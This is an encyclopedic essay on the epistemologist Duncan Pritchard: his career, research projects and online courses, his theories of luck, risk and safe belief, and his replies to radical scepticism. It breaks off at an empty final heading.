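# Duncan Pritchard: career, books and public work

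## How did Duncan Pritchard reach Edinburgh and Irvine, and what did he run there?

Duncan Pritchard is a British philosopher who works on the theory of knowledge. He took his doctorate at the University of St Andrews and became a professor at Stirling. He held the Chair in Epistemology at the University of Edinburgh from 2007 and is now Distinguished Professor of Philosophy at the University of California, Irvine. His books deal mostly with the place of luck in knowledge and with the sceptical argument that we know little or nothing about the world around us. He has also led research projects, helped build some very large online courses and taken philosophy teaching into Scottish prisons.

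Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that asks what knowledge is, how we get it and whether we have it. A gambler who backs the winning horse on a hunch has a true belief about the race, but few people would say he knew the result, and epistemologists try to state what he lacked. They also study the sources of knowledge, such as perception, memory, reasoning and the word of other people, from whom most of us learn nearly everything we know about history or medicine. Sceptics argue that if we cannot rule out that all our experience is an illusion, we may not even know that we have hands. Some of the field is more practical, and Pritchard has written about what should count as evidence in court and what schools should aim for when they try to make pupils knowledgeable.

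### From Wolverhampton to a chair

Pritchard came to philosophy a good deal by chance. He told Michel Croce, in *Conversation with Duncan Pritchard* (2017), that he grew up in a working-class family in Wolverhampton and was the first of them to go away to university. He meant to spend a year earning money by clearing an overgrown graveyard, then read English literature at Oxford. But both his parents lost their jobs in a recession, which also ended the funding for his job. He had already applied to five northern universities, chosen more or less at random, because his school advised pupils to apply even if they planned a year out. He accepted the first one that replied, Hull, which happened to be the only one where he had applied for philosophy together with literature. By the end of his first year he had switched to philosophy alone.

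At Hull, Pritchard mostly read Continental thinkers such as Foucault and Heidegger. He came round to analytic philosophy, the dominant style in English-speaking departments, only in the second half of his degree. In his final year he asked his dissertation supervisor who the best analytic philosopher in the country was. The supervisor named Crispin Wright, and Pritchard applied to St Andrews to work under Wright.

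Pritchard originally planned to write his thesis on truth. He told Luca Moretti in *Interview with Duncan Pritchard* (2016) that he changed his mind after a class of Wright's led him to *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein's late notebooks on knowledge and doubt, and to three books on scepticism by Barry Stroud, Michael Williams and Marie McGinn. He wrote instead on Wittgenstein's "hinges", the basic certainties that giving reasons presupposes, and on how they might help to answer the sceptic. He has continued to work on the subject, though his view of hinges has changed.

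The University of St Andrews's *Our placement record* and Pritchard's entry on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, both date his doctorate to 2000. The St Andrews list covers doctoral graduates of both St Andrews and Stirling, which may be why some profiles credit him with a Stirling doctorate. Under 2001, it includes Jesper Kallestrup, who later helped Pritchard run his first big project at Edinburgh, and Annalisa Coliva, now his colleague at Irvine.

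Pritchard had no money of his own, and he told Croce that at one point he would have had to give up without a friend's financial help. He also thinks he was lucky in his timing. The Research Assessment Exercise, a national scheme for rating university departments by their research, had begun to make publications matter more than having gone to the right school, and he published early and often. He got a temporary post straight after his doctorate. A grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, then helped him write his first book, *Epistemic Luck* (2005).

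The author's note to *Epistemic Luck* lists Pritchard in the philosophy department at Stirling. He was a full professor there by April 2007, when the philosophy blog Leiter Reports reported in *Pritchard from Stirling to Edinburgh* that he had accepted a chair at Edinburgh. The blog described him as one of Britain's leading young epistemologists. He had gone from doctoral student to a chair at Edinburgh in about seven years.

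### Edinburgh and the Eidyn centre

According to his Coursera biography, Pritchard joined Edinburgh in 2007 as "the new Chair in Epistemology", a full professorship. He told Moretti that after the 2008 national research assessment, a research centre seemed the natural next step for Edinburgh's philosophers, who already had the 2014 assessment in mind. In 2012 the university founded Eidyn, the Edinburgh Centre for Epistemology, Mind and Normativity (normativity concerns what we ought to do or think). Epistemic Value Stirling announced the launch that August in *New Edinburgh Research Centre* (2012), and the Scots Philosophical Association identified Pritchard as its director in *New research centre at Edinburgh*.

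Eidyn's operating budget was only £15,000 a year, according to the University of Edinburgh's 2014 submission to the national assessors, *Environment template (REF5)*. The centre aimed to use this money to win much larger outside grants. A philosopher with a promising project would pilot it there, with a series of seminars, a workshop and detailed comments from colleagues on the draft application, before approaching a funder. By the time of the submission, the university credited Eidyn with about £1 million in external awards, roughly half of which came from Pritchard's first project.

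Pritchard told Moretti that by late 2016 the centre had hosted more than thirty projects, most of them with outside money. Some of the biggest belonged to other people. The European Research Council had given large grants to Michela Massimi, for work on realism in science, and to Andy Clark, for work on how the brain predicts its own experience. The totals therefore show more about Pritchard's work as an organiser than about his own research. They come from the centre's director and from documents that a university writes to get a good rating, though there is no particular reason to doubt them.

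### Three projects and about £2.4 million

In May 2018 Pritchard introduced himself to an online philosophy forum in *I’m Duncan Pritchard, philosopher working on knowledge, scepticism, applied epistemology*, where he listed the three projects he considered the highlights, with their approximate funding. Extended Knowledge received about £510,000 from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, the British public funder for the humanities. The Templeton Foundation, an American charity, gave about £1.5 million to Philosophy, Science and Religion Online and about £400,000 to the Intellectual Humility MOOC, a massive open online course that is free and open to anyone.

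Extended Knowledge ran from 2013 to 2015 and was the most conventional research project of the three. It examined what would follow for the theory of knowledge if extended cognition, the thesis that tools outside the body can become part of a person's thinking, were true. Pritchard was well placed to study this because Andy Clark, the thesis's best-known defender, worked in the same department. Pritchard told the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2015) that he believed his 2010 article on the question was the first. He led the project with Clark and Kallestrup, and two postdoctoral researchers, Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos, completed the team.

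According to the Extended Knowledge Project's *The Project*, the work had two branches. One dealt with how knowledge extends through objects and technology, and the other with how it extends through people, so that a group might know something by dividing up the thinking. The team built a network of around fifty researchers, wrote a long survey article, "Varieties of Externalism" (2014), and edited two volumes for Oxford University Press, *Extended Epistemology* and *Socially Extended Epistemology*.

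Pritchard and colleagues in education also took the ideas into local classrooms. A follow-on project studied how pupils at special needs schools, chiefly the Royal Blind School, use assistive technology to gain knowledge. The University of Edinburgh's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)*, its submission to the 2021 assessment, describes both but gives no results. Blind pupils' use of their devices is a much better test of a theory about tools becoming part of the mind than the usual thought experiments, so the findings would be good to know.

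Philosophy, Science and Religion Online was three times the size and mainly a teaching project. Pritchard and Massimi, with colleagues in Edinburgh's School of Divinity, were already talking to Templeton about a large project on science and religion when the university wrote its 2014 submission. Two years later Pritchard told Moretti that Templeton was funding new MOOCs and an online master's degree in philosophy, science and religion, run jointly with Divinity. The degree and a MOOC of the same name were both running by the 2021 submission.

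The third grant paid for a course on intellectual humility, which Pritchard understands as being ready to listen to other people and take their reasons seriously. The University of Edinburgh confirms that he led the course and that Templeton funded it, and says he also led another, *Know Thyself*.

The Extended Knowledge sum is the best supported of the three. Edinburgh gave the national assessors the same figure, about £510,000, several years before Pritchard's statement. That is an official account, though it comes from the recipient and not the research council. The only support for the two Templeton sums is Pritchard's own statement. If all three sums are right, they total about £2.4 million, nearly four fifths of which went to projects built around online courses.

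### The introductory course

Templeton's interest in online teaching at Edinburgh makes more sense given the earlier success of *Introduction to Philosophy*, a MOOC that members of the department taught together. Pritchard told Moretti in November 2016 that it would soon pass a million enrolments, and he wrote in the 2018 introduction that it was "for one time the world's most popular MOOC".

The University of Edinburgh gives a lower figure. In its 2021 submission, it counted 568,392 learners from 197 countries across two philosophy MOOCs, which involved 23 permanent members of staff. The difference between people and sign-ups doesn't fully explain the gap, because the university also calls the 568,000 "enrolments" in the same document. The count may leave out students who joined before the assessment period began, but then more than 400,000 would have had to join in the course's early days,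 which seems a lot. The lower figure is safer to quote because it is exact and the university gave it to outside assessors.

Pritchard has said that his MOOC was "for one time" the world's most popular. The closest thing to a check is the university's statement that its courses ranked second among all humanities MOOCs in 2017. The university mentions this alongside favourable reviews, so the ranking probably reflects students' opinions of the courses rather than enrolment. It doesn't rule out Pritchard's claim, because the course could have ranked first overall in an earlier year. But when he spoke to Moretti earlier, in 2016, he called it only one of the world's most popular online courses, and without enrolment figures for its rivals, that more modest claim is more credible.

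### Philosophy in Scottish prisons

Pritchard and his colleagues also used the same course in prisons, to find out whether learning philosophy could develop prisoners' intellectual character (settled habits of good thinking) and, through it, their character more generally. They worked with the Scottish Prison Service, New College Lanarkshire and Moray House, Edinburgh's school of education.

The teaching combined an offline version of the MOOC with Community of Philosophical Inquiry, a method in which a group reasons through a question together, guided by a teacher. During the teaching, the researchers looked for signs of particular traits. Pritchard told Croce that these included intellectual tenacity, creativity in solving problems, the ability to set out one's reasoning and responsiveness to others' reasons.

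He called the results far more impressive than the team could have hoped. He said the prisoners developed the traits in question and gained self-esteem and respect for others. He also said the project had transformed education in at least two Scottish prisons, and that the team was planning follow-up work to extend it. "Philosophy in Prisons" appeared in the journal *Teaching Philosophy* in 2019, according to Exaly's citation index, *Duncan Pritchard publications by year*.

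Pritchard's account to Croce mentions no comparison group, and without one it is hard to tell what caused the change. Prisoners who spend weeks in a small group with an attentive teacher might become more confident and considerate whether they are studying philosophy or drama. The observers also knew which traits they hoped to see. And a prisoner who gives reasons and listens patiently in a philosophy discussion is doing what the class requires, which doesn't show that he has a settled trait he carries back to the wing.

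A stronger test would randomly assign prisoners to philosophy or another discussion course, and have assessors who did not know which group was which evaluate them before, after and again some months later. That is difficult to arrange in a prison, and the Edinburgh study was a reasonable first step. It supports the claim that prisoners can do this kind of philosophy and that they show the traits when they do, but it leaves open whether philosophy produced those traits and whether they last.

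### Irvine, honours and present post

Pritchard moved to California between January 2017 and May 2018. In January 2017, Croce introduced him as Chair in Epistemology at Edinburgh and director of Eidyn, without mentioning Irvine. The May 2018 notice for his online question session, which BernardJOrtcutt and r/Science AMAs archived in 2023 as *AMA Announcement*, described him as Chancellor's Professor of Philosophy at Irvine and Professor of Philosophy at Edinburgh. He kept both posts for a while, and *Anti-Luck Epistemology and Pragmatic Encroachment*, his article from about 2020, still lists both universities under his name.

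He received most of his formal honours while at Edinburgh. He won a Philip Leverhulme Prize in 2007, worth £70,000 according to the university. The Royal Society of Edinburgh, Scotland's national academy, elected him a Fellow in 2011, and in 2013 he gave the annual Soochow Lectures in Philosophy in Taiwan.

In November 2025, UC Irvine congratulated Pritchard on placing fifth in a *Leiter Reports* list of the most cited living philosophers in metaphysics and epistemology, with 16,800 citations. This is good evidence that people in the field feel they have to deal with his work, but not that they agree with it, since papers written to refute him count towards the total. Citation totals also favour philosophers who publish a great deal, as he does.

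In 2018 Pritchard was editor-in-chief of *Oxford Bibliographies: Philosophy*, an online guide to the literature, and co-editor-in-chief of the *International Journal for the Study of Skepticism*. He was also editing two book series, Palgrave Innovations in Philosophy and Brill Studies in Skepticism. His textbook *What is this thing called Knowledge?*, first published in 2006, reached its fourth edition in 2018.

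UC Irvine's *Core faculty* lists Pritchard as Distinguished Professor of Philosophy, though some profiles, including Coursera's, still use his old title, Chancellor's Professor. He also directs the university's Center for Knowledge, Technology and Society. UC Irvine's *People* page lists Coliva, his near-contemporary from St Andrews, as the center's deputy director.

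## What does Pritchard say about luck, risk and knowledge?

Suppose you see what looks like a sheep in a field and conclude that there is a sheep there. The animal you see is actually a big hairy dog, but a real sheep is standing behind it, out of view. Your belief is true and you had a good reason for it, yet hardly anyone would say that you knew. The example comes from Roderick Chisholm, and it illustrates a problem that Edmund Gettier raised in a short 1963 article. Many philosophers had taken knowledge to be justified true belief, and Gettier showed that a belief can be both justified and true without being knowledge.

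For decades afterwards, epistemologists proposed extra conditions on knowledge and tested each one against new examples. Pritchard thought this approach was piecemeal. In *Epistemic Luck* (2005), which also contains his first answer to the sceptic, he started from the widely accepted idea that knowledge excludes luck. His method, which he calls anti-luck epistemology, is to define luck, identify which kind knowledge excludes, and derive the missing condition from there.

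Pritchard had assumed that somebody must already have defined luck. He told Croce he was surprised to find that philosophers had mostly left it undefined, though they relied on it in ethics, political philosophy and the study of causation. Psychologists had a body of research on when people call an event lucky or risky, and Pritchard drew on it for his own definition.

### What makes an event lucky

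On Pritchard's modal account, an event is lucky if it happens but could easily have failed to happen. Philosophers make "easily" more precise using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. A world is close if it differs little from the actual one. A lucky event happens in the actual world but not in close worlds where the relevant starting conditions are the same. Pritchard (2020), in *Anti-risk virtue epistemology*, gives the example of a war reporter whom a sniper's bullet narrowly misses. With the sniper still there and firing, the reporter could easily have died. Luck comes in degrees, so a miss by inches is luckier than a miss by several feet.

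An event can be very improbable and still be a close possibility, in the sense that little would have to change for it to happen. If a lottery draws six balls from 49, there are 13,983,816 possible combinations, so a single ticket has about one chance in 14 million. Yet for that ticket to win, only the way six balls settle in a drum would have to change. If a bet on North Korea winning the football World Cup had the same odds, far more would have to change for it to win. The team would have to improve enormously, or a series of strong opponents would have to collapse.

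Pritchard thinks his account explains why people buy lottery tickets but don't bet on hopeless teams at similar odds. He points to the British lottery's old slogan, "It could be you!", where "could" can hardly refer to probability. People may also buy tickets because the jackpot is huge, so their behaviour is weak evidence for his account, though the contrast between the two events doesn't depend on that evidence.

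Jennifer Lackey attacked the modal account in "What Luck Is Not" (2008) with cases of luck that could not easily have gone otherwise. In one, a dying woman, Sophie, buries her treasure in the only spot in her favourite corner of an island where roses will grow. A month later Vincent, who knows nothing of the treasure, goes to the same corner to plant a rose bush in memory of his mother. He too picks the only suitable spot and digs up the treasure. Both had firm reasons for choosing that spot, so Vincent finds the treasure in all the close possible worlds, yet his discovery still seems a great stroke of luck.

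Calling Vincent's find a coincidence rather than luck sounds like a decision about how to use the word. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *The Philosophy of Luck*, a collection Pritchard co-edited, describes several other accounts of luck, including Wayne Riggs's view that luck is a matter of lacking control. Pritchard calls his own account the leading one, but concedes that this is largely because it had no fully developed rival for some time. Lackey's case is a weaker objection to his theory of knowledge than to his theory of luck, because knowledge might still require that a belief could not easily have been false, even if some luck is not modal.

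### Safe belief

Some luck is harmless to knowledge. A person who happens to walk past an open door and overhears a secret is lucky to have the evidence, but can still know the secret. Pritchard's paper *Epistemic Luck* describes several harmless kinds of luck like this. He calls the harmful kind veritic luck, which occurs when it is a matter of luck that a belief is true, given how the person formed it.

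Combining the modal account of luck with that definition gives the safety condition. A true belief is safe if the person could not easily have formed a false belief on the same basis. The belief about the sheep is not safe, because the sheep could easily have wandered off and left only the dog. Mark Sainsbury, Ernest Sosa and Timothy Williamson had already defended versions of safety. Pritchard's contribution was to derive the condition from an account of luck, which also gave him a reason to hold the basis of the belief fixed.

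Safety also helps with a puzzle about the lottery. Anna holds one of those tickets and, before checking the result, concludes from the odds alone that it has lost. She is right, and her chance of error was one in 14 million, but most people would hesitate to say that she knows. She then reads the winning numbers in a newspaper. Suppose the newspaper misprints one draw in 100,000. We readily say that she now knows the numbers, even though this belief is about 140 times more likely to be wrong than her belief about her ticket was.

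Pritchard argues that Anna's first belief could easily have been false, since only a few balls had to fall differently, while a reliable newspaper takes care to print the right result. A critic might answer that a misprint takes only one typing mistake. Presumably several people would also have to miss the mistake, but we have no unit for measuring how close a possibility is to what actually happened. We may decide first that Anna has knowledge, and only then judge the misprint to be remote.

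### The archer, the dog and the barns

Pritchard argues that knowledge requires more than safety. He imagines a man called Temp who forms beliefs about a room's temperature by reading a broken thermometer that fluctuates at random. A hidden helper watches the thermometer and adjusts the heating to match its reading. Temp's beliefs are always true and could not easily be false, but he doesn't know the temperature, because his success doesn't come from any ability of his.

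One response is to make ability central to the theory. Sosa, John Greco and Linda Zagzebski each developed a view on which to know is to reach the truth because of one's own cognitive ability, such as good eyesight or sound reasoning. Pritchard calls this robust virtue epistemology. On Greco's version, which Pritchard mostly discusses, "because of" means that the success is primarily due to the ability. Knowledge then becomes a kind of achievement, which would explain why it is worth more than a lucky true belief. Pritchard told Croce that he had very much wanted to make the view work. He explains why he gave it up in his part of *The Nature and Value of Knowledge* (2010), a book he wrote with Alan Millar and Adrian Haddock.

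If an archer shoots skilfully at a target, but a dog leaps up, catches the arrow in flight and sticks it in the target, the hit is not her achievement. Pritchard calls this intervening luck, and the sheep case has the same structure. If the dog instead jumps and just misses, the arrow flies straight to the target, though it could easily not have done. This is environmental luck, and here the hit seems to be the archer's achievement, since nothing interfered with her shot.

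Alvin Goldman made the corresponding example about knowledge famous. A driver looks at a barn in good light and believes that it is a barn. He doesn't realise that nearly everything else in the district that looks like a barn is only a painted front. He is looking at a real one, and he gets it right because of his eyesight, but he would have been wrong if he had looked at a neighbouring field. Pritchard concludes that the driver has achieved something with his ability but doesn't know that it is a barn, because his belief is unsafe.

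Sosa accepts that the belief is unsafe but denies that this rules out knowledge. He discusses a similar case in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), where a joker controls both the colour of a surface and the light on it. You see a red surface in white light, but the joker might just as easily have shone red light on a white one. Sosa holds that you have "animal" knowledge, the basic kind, because your belief is correct through your competence. You lack only "reflective" knowledge, which also requires a competent grasp of how reliable your belief is. This is a reasonable position, and many people who are sure that the sheep case isn't knowledge are much less sure about the barn case.

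Greco answers the problem differently, arguing that abilities are relative to surroundings. A driver who can tell barns from other things in ordinary countryside may lack that ability in a district full of fakes, so his success in identifying a real barn there would not come from ability.

Pritchard and Jesper Kallestrup designed a further case to block this move. Two women are exact physical duplicates with the same past, present surroundings and normal surroundings, and both look at a real barn. They differ only in what could easily have happened. On one woman's planet, for example, a film company nearly replaced the barn with a painted front that morning. On any plausible account of ability, there is no difference between the women, yet only one of their beliefs is safe.

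The case shows that ability can't guarantee safety, but not that knowledge needs safety. Anyone who agrees with Sosa about the joker will probably say that both women know. If anything, a film set that nobody built seems a weaker reason to deny knowledge than a district full of actual fakes.

### Knowing more or less than one's ability would suggest

Pritchard argues more broadly that whether someone knows something often depends on factors outside their cognitive ability. He calls this epistemic dependence. The barn driver illustrates its negative form. He shows enough ability to have knowledge in normal conditions, but he lacks it here because of his surroundings.

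Dependence can also be positive. A visitor gets off a train in a strange city and asks a sensible-looking passer-by the way to the museum. The passer-by knows and tells her, so now she knows too, though most of the credit belongs to the passer-by. Pritchard thinks she still has to use some judgement about whom to ask and what to believe, but a little is enough in a place where people are generally honest and well informed.

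These two forms of dependence create conflicting requirements for robust virtue epistemology. Its defenders have to ask more of the knower's ability if they want to exclude the barn driver, but less if they want to include the visitor. Greco has compared the visitor to a footballer who taps the ball into an empty net after a brilliant pass and still deserves credit for the goal. That seems right, but it is hard to maintain that the goal is *primarily* the scorer's work. If the theory requires less than that, excluding the barn driver becomes harder.

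On Pritchard's own theory, anti-luck virtue epistemology, someone knows something if and only if their belief is true and safe, and its safety is due in significant part to their own cognitive ability. The barn driver doesn't know, because the driver's belief isn't safe. Temp doesn't know either, because his belief is safe only thanks to his helper. The visitor does know, because her modest good sense plays a significant part, though not the main one, in her ending up with a safe belief.

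A lot depends on the word "significant", but the theory does not specify how much is enough. It is unclear, for example, whether the visitor would have done enough by asking the first person she saw without a thought. It is tempting to settle the question by first deciding whether she knows. Some vagueness may be unavoidable, since our everyday judgements about knowledge are vague too. The more serious problem, which Pritchard regretted, is that the simple explanation of why knowledge is valuable no longer works if knowledge and achievement can each occur without the other.

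### Why he moved from luck to risk

Pritchard then found a gap in his own theory that, he told Croce, nobody else had noticed. If an event is lucky when it could easily have failed to happen, then a true belief is lucky when the person could easily have failed to form one. A person can fail to form a true belief by believing something false, but also by forming no belief on the matter.

Someone might remember perfectly well that the Battle of Hastings was in 1066, but have confidence that comes and goes for no good reason. On another day, with the same memory, she would have doubted herself and formed no belief. On a strict reading of the modal account, her true belief is therefore lucky and she doesn't know the date, which is plainly the wrong result. In 2005 Pritchard had persuaded himself that holding the basis of the belief fixed would deal with such cases, but here the basis is the same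 and she still sometimes lacks the belief.

A second difficulty concerned truths that could not have been otherwise. Suppose a man tosses a coin to decide what to believe about 2+2. If it lands heads, he will believe that 2+2=4, and if it lands tails, that 2+2=5. It lands heads. Since 2+2=4 is true in every possible world, his belief could not have been false, so it looks safe. Pritchard had always replied that we should consider everything the coin might have led him to believe, including that 2+2=5. This gives the right answer, but nothing in his account of luck justified widening the test.

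He found the justification in the idea of risk. An assessment of risk always concerns a particular unwanted outcome, which he calls the risk event. A flight may carry a low risk of a crash and a high risk of a noisy neighbour. On the modal account, the risk is higher when the nearest possible world in which the risk event happens is closer to the actual world. For knowledge, Pritchard takes the risk event to be forming a false belief on the same basis as the belief being assessed. The doubter at Hastings runs little risk of that, since at worst she would have no belief. The coin-tosser runs a high risk of it, whichever false sum he would have believed.

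In "Epistemic Risk" (2016), Pritchard replaced anti-luck epistemology with anti-risk epistemology, and his theory of knowledge became anti-risk virtue epistemology. The theory's structure and its verdicts on the main cases stayed the same. The change mainly gave him a reason for details he had previously added without one. It also lets him assess more than knowledge. An inquirer risks reaching no answer as well as a wrong one, and may accept more of one risk to reduce the other. Pritchard suggests that a science may do best when some of its researchers work cautiously and others pursue ideas that are unlikely to succeed.

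He also hoped that the change would embarrass philosophers who accept lucky knowledge. He argues that knowledge with a high risk of error sounds like a contradiction, while "lucky knowledge" doesn't sound absurd, and that we worry about bad luck only because we worry about risk. He thinks we missed this in Gettier cases because we are told at the start that the belief is true, so we look back on it as a lucky escape.

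This argument is weaker than it looks. In a conversation with the science writer Michael Shermer, *How Much Credit Do You Deserve for Your Life?* (2026), Pritchard described luck and risk as almost the same thing from two perspectives. When a sniper fires at you and misses, you were at high risk before the shot and are lucky after it. But if luck and risk are that similar, calling the barn driver's belief risky only restates, in less attractive terms, that the driver could easily have been wrong, which Sosa already accepts.

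### Tempting Fate

Pritchard set out the modal account of risk in *Risk* (2015), where he argued that the standard probabilistic account misses one kind of risk. He also applied the modal account to the question of how much error a just criminal justice system can tolerate. *Tempting Fate*, which Princeton University Press published on 25 August 2026, explains the idea to general readers in terms of "fragility" rather than possible worlds. An outcome is fragile if very little would have to change for it to happen.

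His main example is Alex Honnold, who in 2017 climbed El Capitan, a rock face of about 3,000 feet in Yosemite, alone and without ropes. In *How to tempt fate without inviting catastrophe*, an essay based on the book, Pritchard argues that the climb was high risk because one small slip would have killed Honnold, even though his death was unlikely. Honnold was a superb climber who had prepared meticulously, so he would have survived most of a hundred attempts. If risk depended only on probability, the climb would therefore count as low risk, which Pritchard considers absurd.

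Pritchard's theory still includes probability, as what he calls the depth of a risk. A novice on the same wall would face the same level of risk as Honnold but a much greater depth, because the novice would almost certainly fall. Skill and preparation reduce the depth of a risk but not its level. Pritchard sees the same pattern in Formula One, where the best drivers stay very close to crashing without doing so.

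Defenders of the probabilistic view can reasonably reply that "unlikely" covers a wide range, and that what counts as a high risk depends on what is at stake. If Honnold had one chance in a hundred of dying, his death was unlikely, but nobody would call an airline low-risk if it lost one flight in a hundred. Sven Ove Hansson, whose surveys Pritchard cites for the probabilistic view, also describes a common technical usage in which risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. By that measure, even a small chance of death is a serious risk. Pritchard's argument works against the crude view that a high risk is simply a likely one, but it doesn't refute the view that risk also depends on the size of the harm.

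Honnold's skill raises another difficulty. In Pritchard's theory of knowledge, ability can make a belief safe by making error a more remote possibility. It is not obvious why climbing ability can't make a fall more remote in the same sense. Perhaps the difference is that, without a rope, even a tiny lapse is fatal. But for a climber as good as Honnold, a tiny lapse may itself be a remote possibility.

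Philip Ebert, Martin Smith and Ian Durbach raised a more technical objection to the modal account in 2020. On this account, if a disaster happens, the risk of it was as high as it could be, because no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself. A passenger who dies when a well-maintained airliner suffers a freak accident would then have taken as great a risk of death as someone who dies juggling dynamite. Pritchard has published a reply, but *An objection to the modal account of risk* (2023) defends the objection against it and also discusses whether risk is objective or varies with one's perspective. Pritchard could try to judge closeness from the passenger's position before take-off, when the accident still looked remote, but he would then have to explain how that differs from judging how probable the accident was.

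The early notices of the book don't address these questions. Princeton University Press's page for *Tempting Fate* (2026) quotes a reviewer who found the theory "thorough and thought-provoking". Arab News's *What We Are Reading Today* (2026) largely repeats the publisher's description.

Pritchard's practical advice is to accept that some risks are worth taking and to reduce their depth. He applies it to careers, marriage and children as well as to mountains, and he points out that caution also carries a risk, that of regretting the paths one didn't take. The advice is sensible, though someone who thinks of risk as probability could give it too. It is easier to follow on a mountain, because Honnold could practise and plan for years before he climbed without a rope, and people can't practise having a first child.

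## How does Pritchard answer the sceptic?

If a scientist had removed your brain last night, put it in a vat and wired it to a computer that fed it your present experiences, you would have no hands, but it would seem to you exactly as if you did. Hardly anyone believes this has happened, but it is hard to say how you know it hasn't, and whether you can know anything about your surroundings if you don't know that. Pritchard first tried to solve this problem in *Epistemic Luck* and returned to it in *Epistemological Disjunctivism* (2012) and *Epistemic Angst* (2015). When Croce asked him in 2017 which of his works he would save if all the others were lost, he chose *Epistemic Angst*.

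Pritchard treats radical scepticism as a paradox. The sceptic points out that several things we already accept cannot all be true, and leaves us to decide which to give up. She doesn't have to claim that nobody knows anything, which would invite the question of how she knows that. Pritchard wants to keep everything we ordinarily accept, so he tries to "undercut" the paradox by showing that it depends on philosophical theory that we have mistaken for common sense.

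### Two arguments that look like one

Pritchard, in *The Sources of Scepticism*, separates two versions of the paradox that philosophers often run together. Both concern knowledge that rests on reasons. The first uses the closure principle. Suppose you know one thing on the basis of reasons, competently deduce a second thing from it, and believe the second because of that deduction, while still knowing the first. According to the principle, you then know the second thing on the basis of reasons too. Applied to hands, the paradox consists of three claims:

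1. I cannot know that I am not a brain in a vat.
2. If I cannot know that I am not a brain in a vat, I cannot know that I have hands.
3. I know that I have hands.

The first claim seems true because my experience would be the same if I were a brain in a vat. The second follows from closure, since if I knew that I had hands, I could deduce, and so know, that I was not a handless brain in a vat. The third is common sense. But the three claims cannot all be true.

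The other version uses the underdetermination principle. If you know that two possibilities exclude each other, and your reasons do not favour the first over the second, then you do not know that the first is true. Someone with no better reason to think she is sitting than standing doesn't know that she is sitting. This gives a second set of inconsistent claims:

1. I cannot have reasons that favour my having hands over my being a brain in a vat.
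2. If I cannot have such reasons, I do not know that I have hands.
3. I know that I have hands.

The first claim draws on a common intuition that you and a brain with exactly your experiences have equally good reasons for what you both believe.

The closure principle requires me to know that I am not a brain in a vat, while the underdetermination principle requires only that I have better reason to think that I have hands than that I am a brain in a vat. A detective can have better reason to suspect the butler than the gardener without knowing that the gardener is innocent. Similarly, my reasons might slightly favour hands over the vat without my knowing that I am not a brain in a vat, so the closure argument would remain unanswered.

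An answer to the closure argument may also fail to answer the underdetermination argument. Even if we can know everyday things without knowing that we are not brains in vats, our reasons for everyday beliefs might be no better than our reasons for the vat hypothesis. It would then be hard to say what made the everyday beliefs knowledge.

Pritchard finds a different assumption behind each argument, and he rejects the two assumptions for separate reasons. The closure argument rests on the "universality of rational evaluation", the idea that nothing in principle stops us from assessing all our beliefs at once. The underdetermination argument rests on the "insularity of reasons", the idea that even our best reasons for beliefs about the world are compatible with massive error.

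### Certainty without reasons

Pritchard uses Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* to argue against the first assumption. Wittgenstein imagines a blind man asking him whether he has two hands. Wittgenstein would not look down to check, because if he doubted that he had two hands, he would have no reason to trust his eyes. We are as certain that we have hands as we are of anything we could offer as evidence for it.

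Pritchard calls such certainties hinge commitments. We don't hold them for reasons and cannot rationally doubt them, because we rely on them whenever we give reasons or raise doubts. He concludes that assessing all our beliefs at once is incoherent, and would remain so however much time or intelligence we had. This also counts against traditional opponents of scepticism who hope to examine all our beliefs and show that they are sound.

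Wittgenstein's examples are varied, including one's own name and never having been to the moon, but Pritchard thinks they all express one underlying certainty, the "über hinge commitment" that we are not radically and fundamentally mistaken. How that certainty is expressed depends on what else we believe. If space travel became routine, the certainty that one has never been to the moon would become an ordinary belief, like the belief that one has never visited a certain English town. Likewise, a patient who wakes in hospital after a car crash may sensibly check whether she still has both hands.

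Oddly, this view implies that in the standard example, under normal conditions, we do not know that we have hands. Pritchard (2019) accepts this in *Skepticism and Epistemic Angst, Redux*, because having hands is then itself a hinge commitment. He would therefore reject the third claim in both lists above. The paradoxes threaten his view more when they concern a belief that rests on reasons, such as the belief that there is a robin in the tree outside. If we imagine that the vat is in a world without robins, the same arguments apply.

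Closure now looks like a problem for Pritchard. If I know about the robin, I can deduce that I am not a brain in that robinless world, and so I seem to come to know a hinge commitment on the basis of reasons. Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick blocked sceptical arguments by rejecting versions of closure. Pritchard thinks his version is too plausible to reject, but argues that it doesn't apply here.

The closure principle is about acquiring beliefs, in the narrow sense of "belief" that is relevant to knowledge. Pritchard holds that you can't believe something in this sense while recognising that you have no reason at all to think it true. If you stayed committed to it, your attitude would be something else, such as wishful thinking. But someone can read Wittgenstein, agree that nothing supports her certainty that she has hands, and remain just as certain. Her hinge commitment is therefore not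 a belief in the narrow sense, and she can't turn it into one by deduction. This lets Pritchard deny the second claim of the closure argument while keeping the closure principle.

### What a zebra has to do with it

Hinge commitments don't help with the underdetermination argument. Even if we can only assess beliefs a few at a time, the sceptic can still argue that our reasons for each are no better than those of a brain in a vat. Pritchard answers with epistemological disjunctivism, which he developed from the work of John McDowell.

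Pritchard holds that in the best conditions, your reason for believing that there is a robin in the tree is that you *see that* there is one, and you can tell by reflection that this is your reason. You can't see that there is a robin unless there is one, so the reason guarantees that your belief is true. A brain in a vat only seems to see a robin, so it has a much weaker reason, although it can't tell the difference. On a more traditional view, your reason is that it looks to you as if there is a robin, and the brain could have the same reason.

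Pritchard argues that your reasons can favour one possibility over another even when you cannot tell the two apart. He distinguishes this favouring support from discriminating support. Martin Kusch illustrates the distinction in *Summa Contra Scepticos* with a visit to the zoo. A visitor sees what looks like a zebra. From where she stands, a mule with painted stripes would look the same, so she has no discriminating support. But she may know that the director is unlikely to trick the public and that the zoo can afford zebras. She may also have seen the animals up close on an earlier visit. All this gives her favouring support for thinking that the animal is a zebra rather than a disguised mule.

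Background knowledge of this kind does not help against the vat hypothesis, because a brain in a vat would seem to remember the same facts about zoos. Pritchard relies instead on seeing the robin, which guarantees that it is there and so decisively favours the robin over the vat hypothesis. He adds that the vat hypothesis is a "bare" possibility, which nobody has given us any reason to take seriously. By contrast, if a keeper said that the zoo had been painting mules, the visitor would have a real reason for doubt.

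The zoo example shows that we can have better reason to believe one of two possibilities that we can't tell apart. But the sceptic will dispute that seeing a robin is a reason of the special kind Pritchard describes, and the example doesn't show that it is.

### Why he combined the two views

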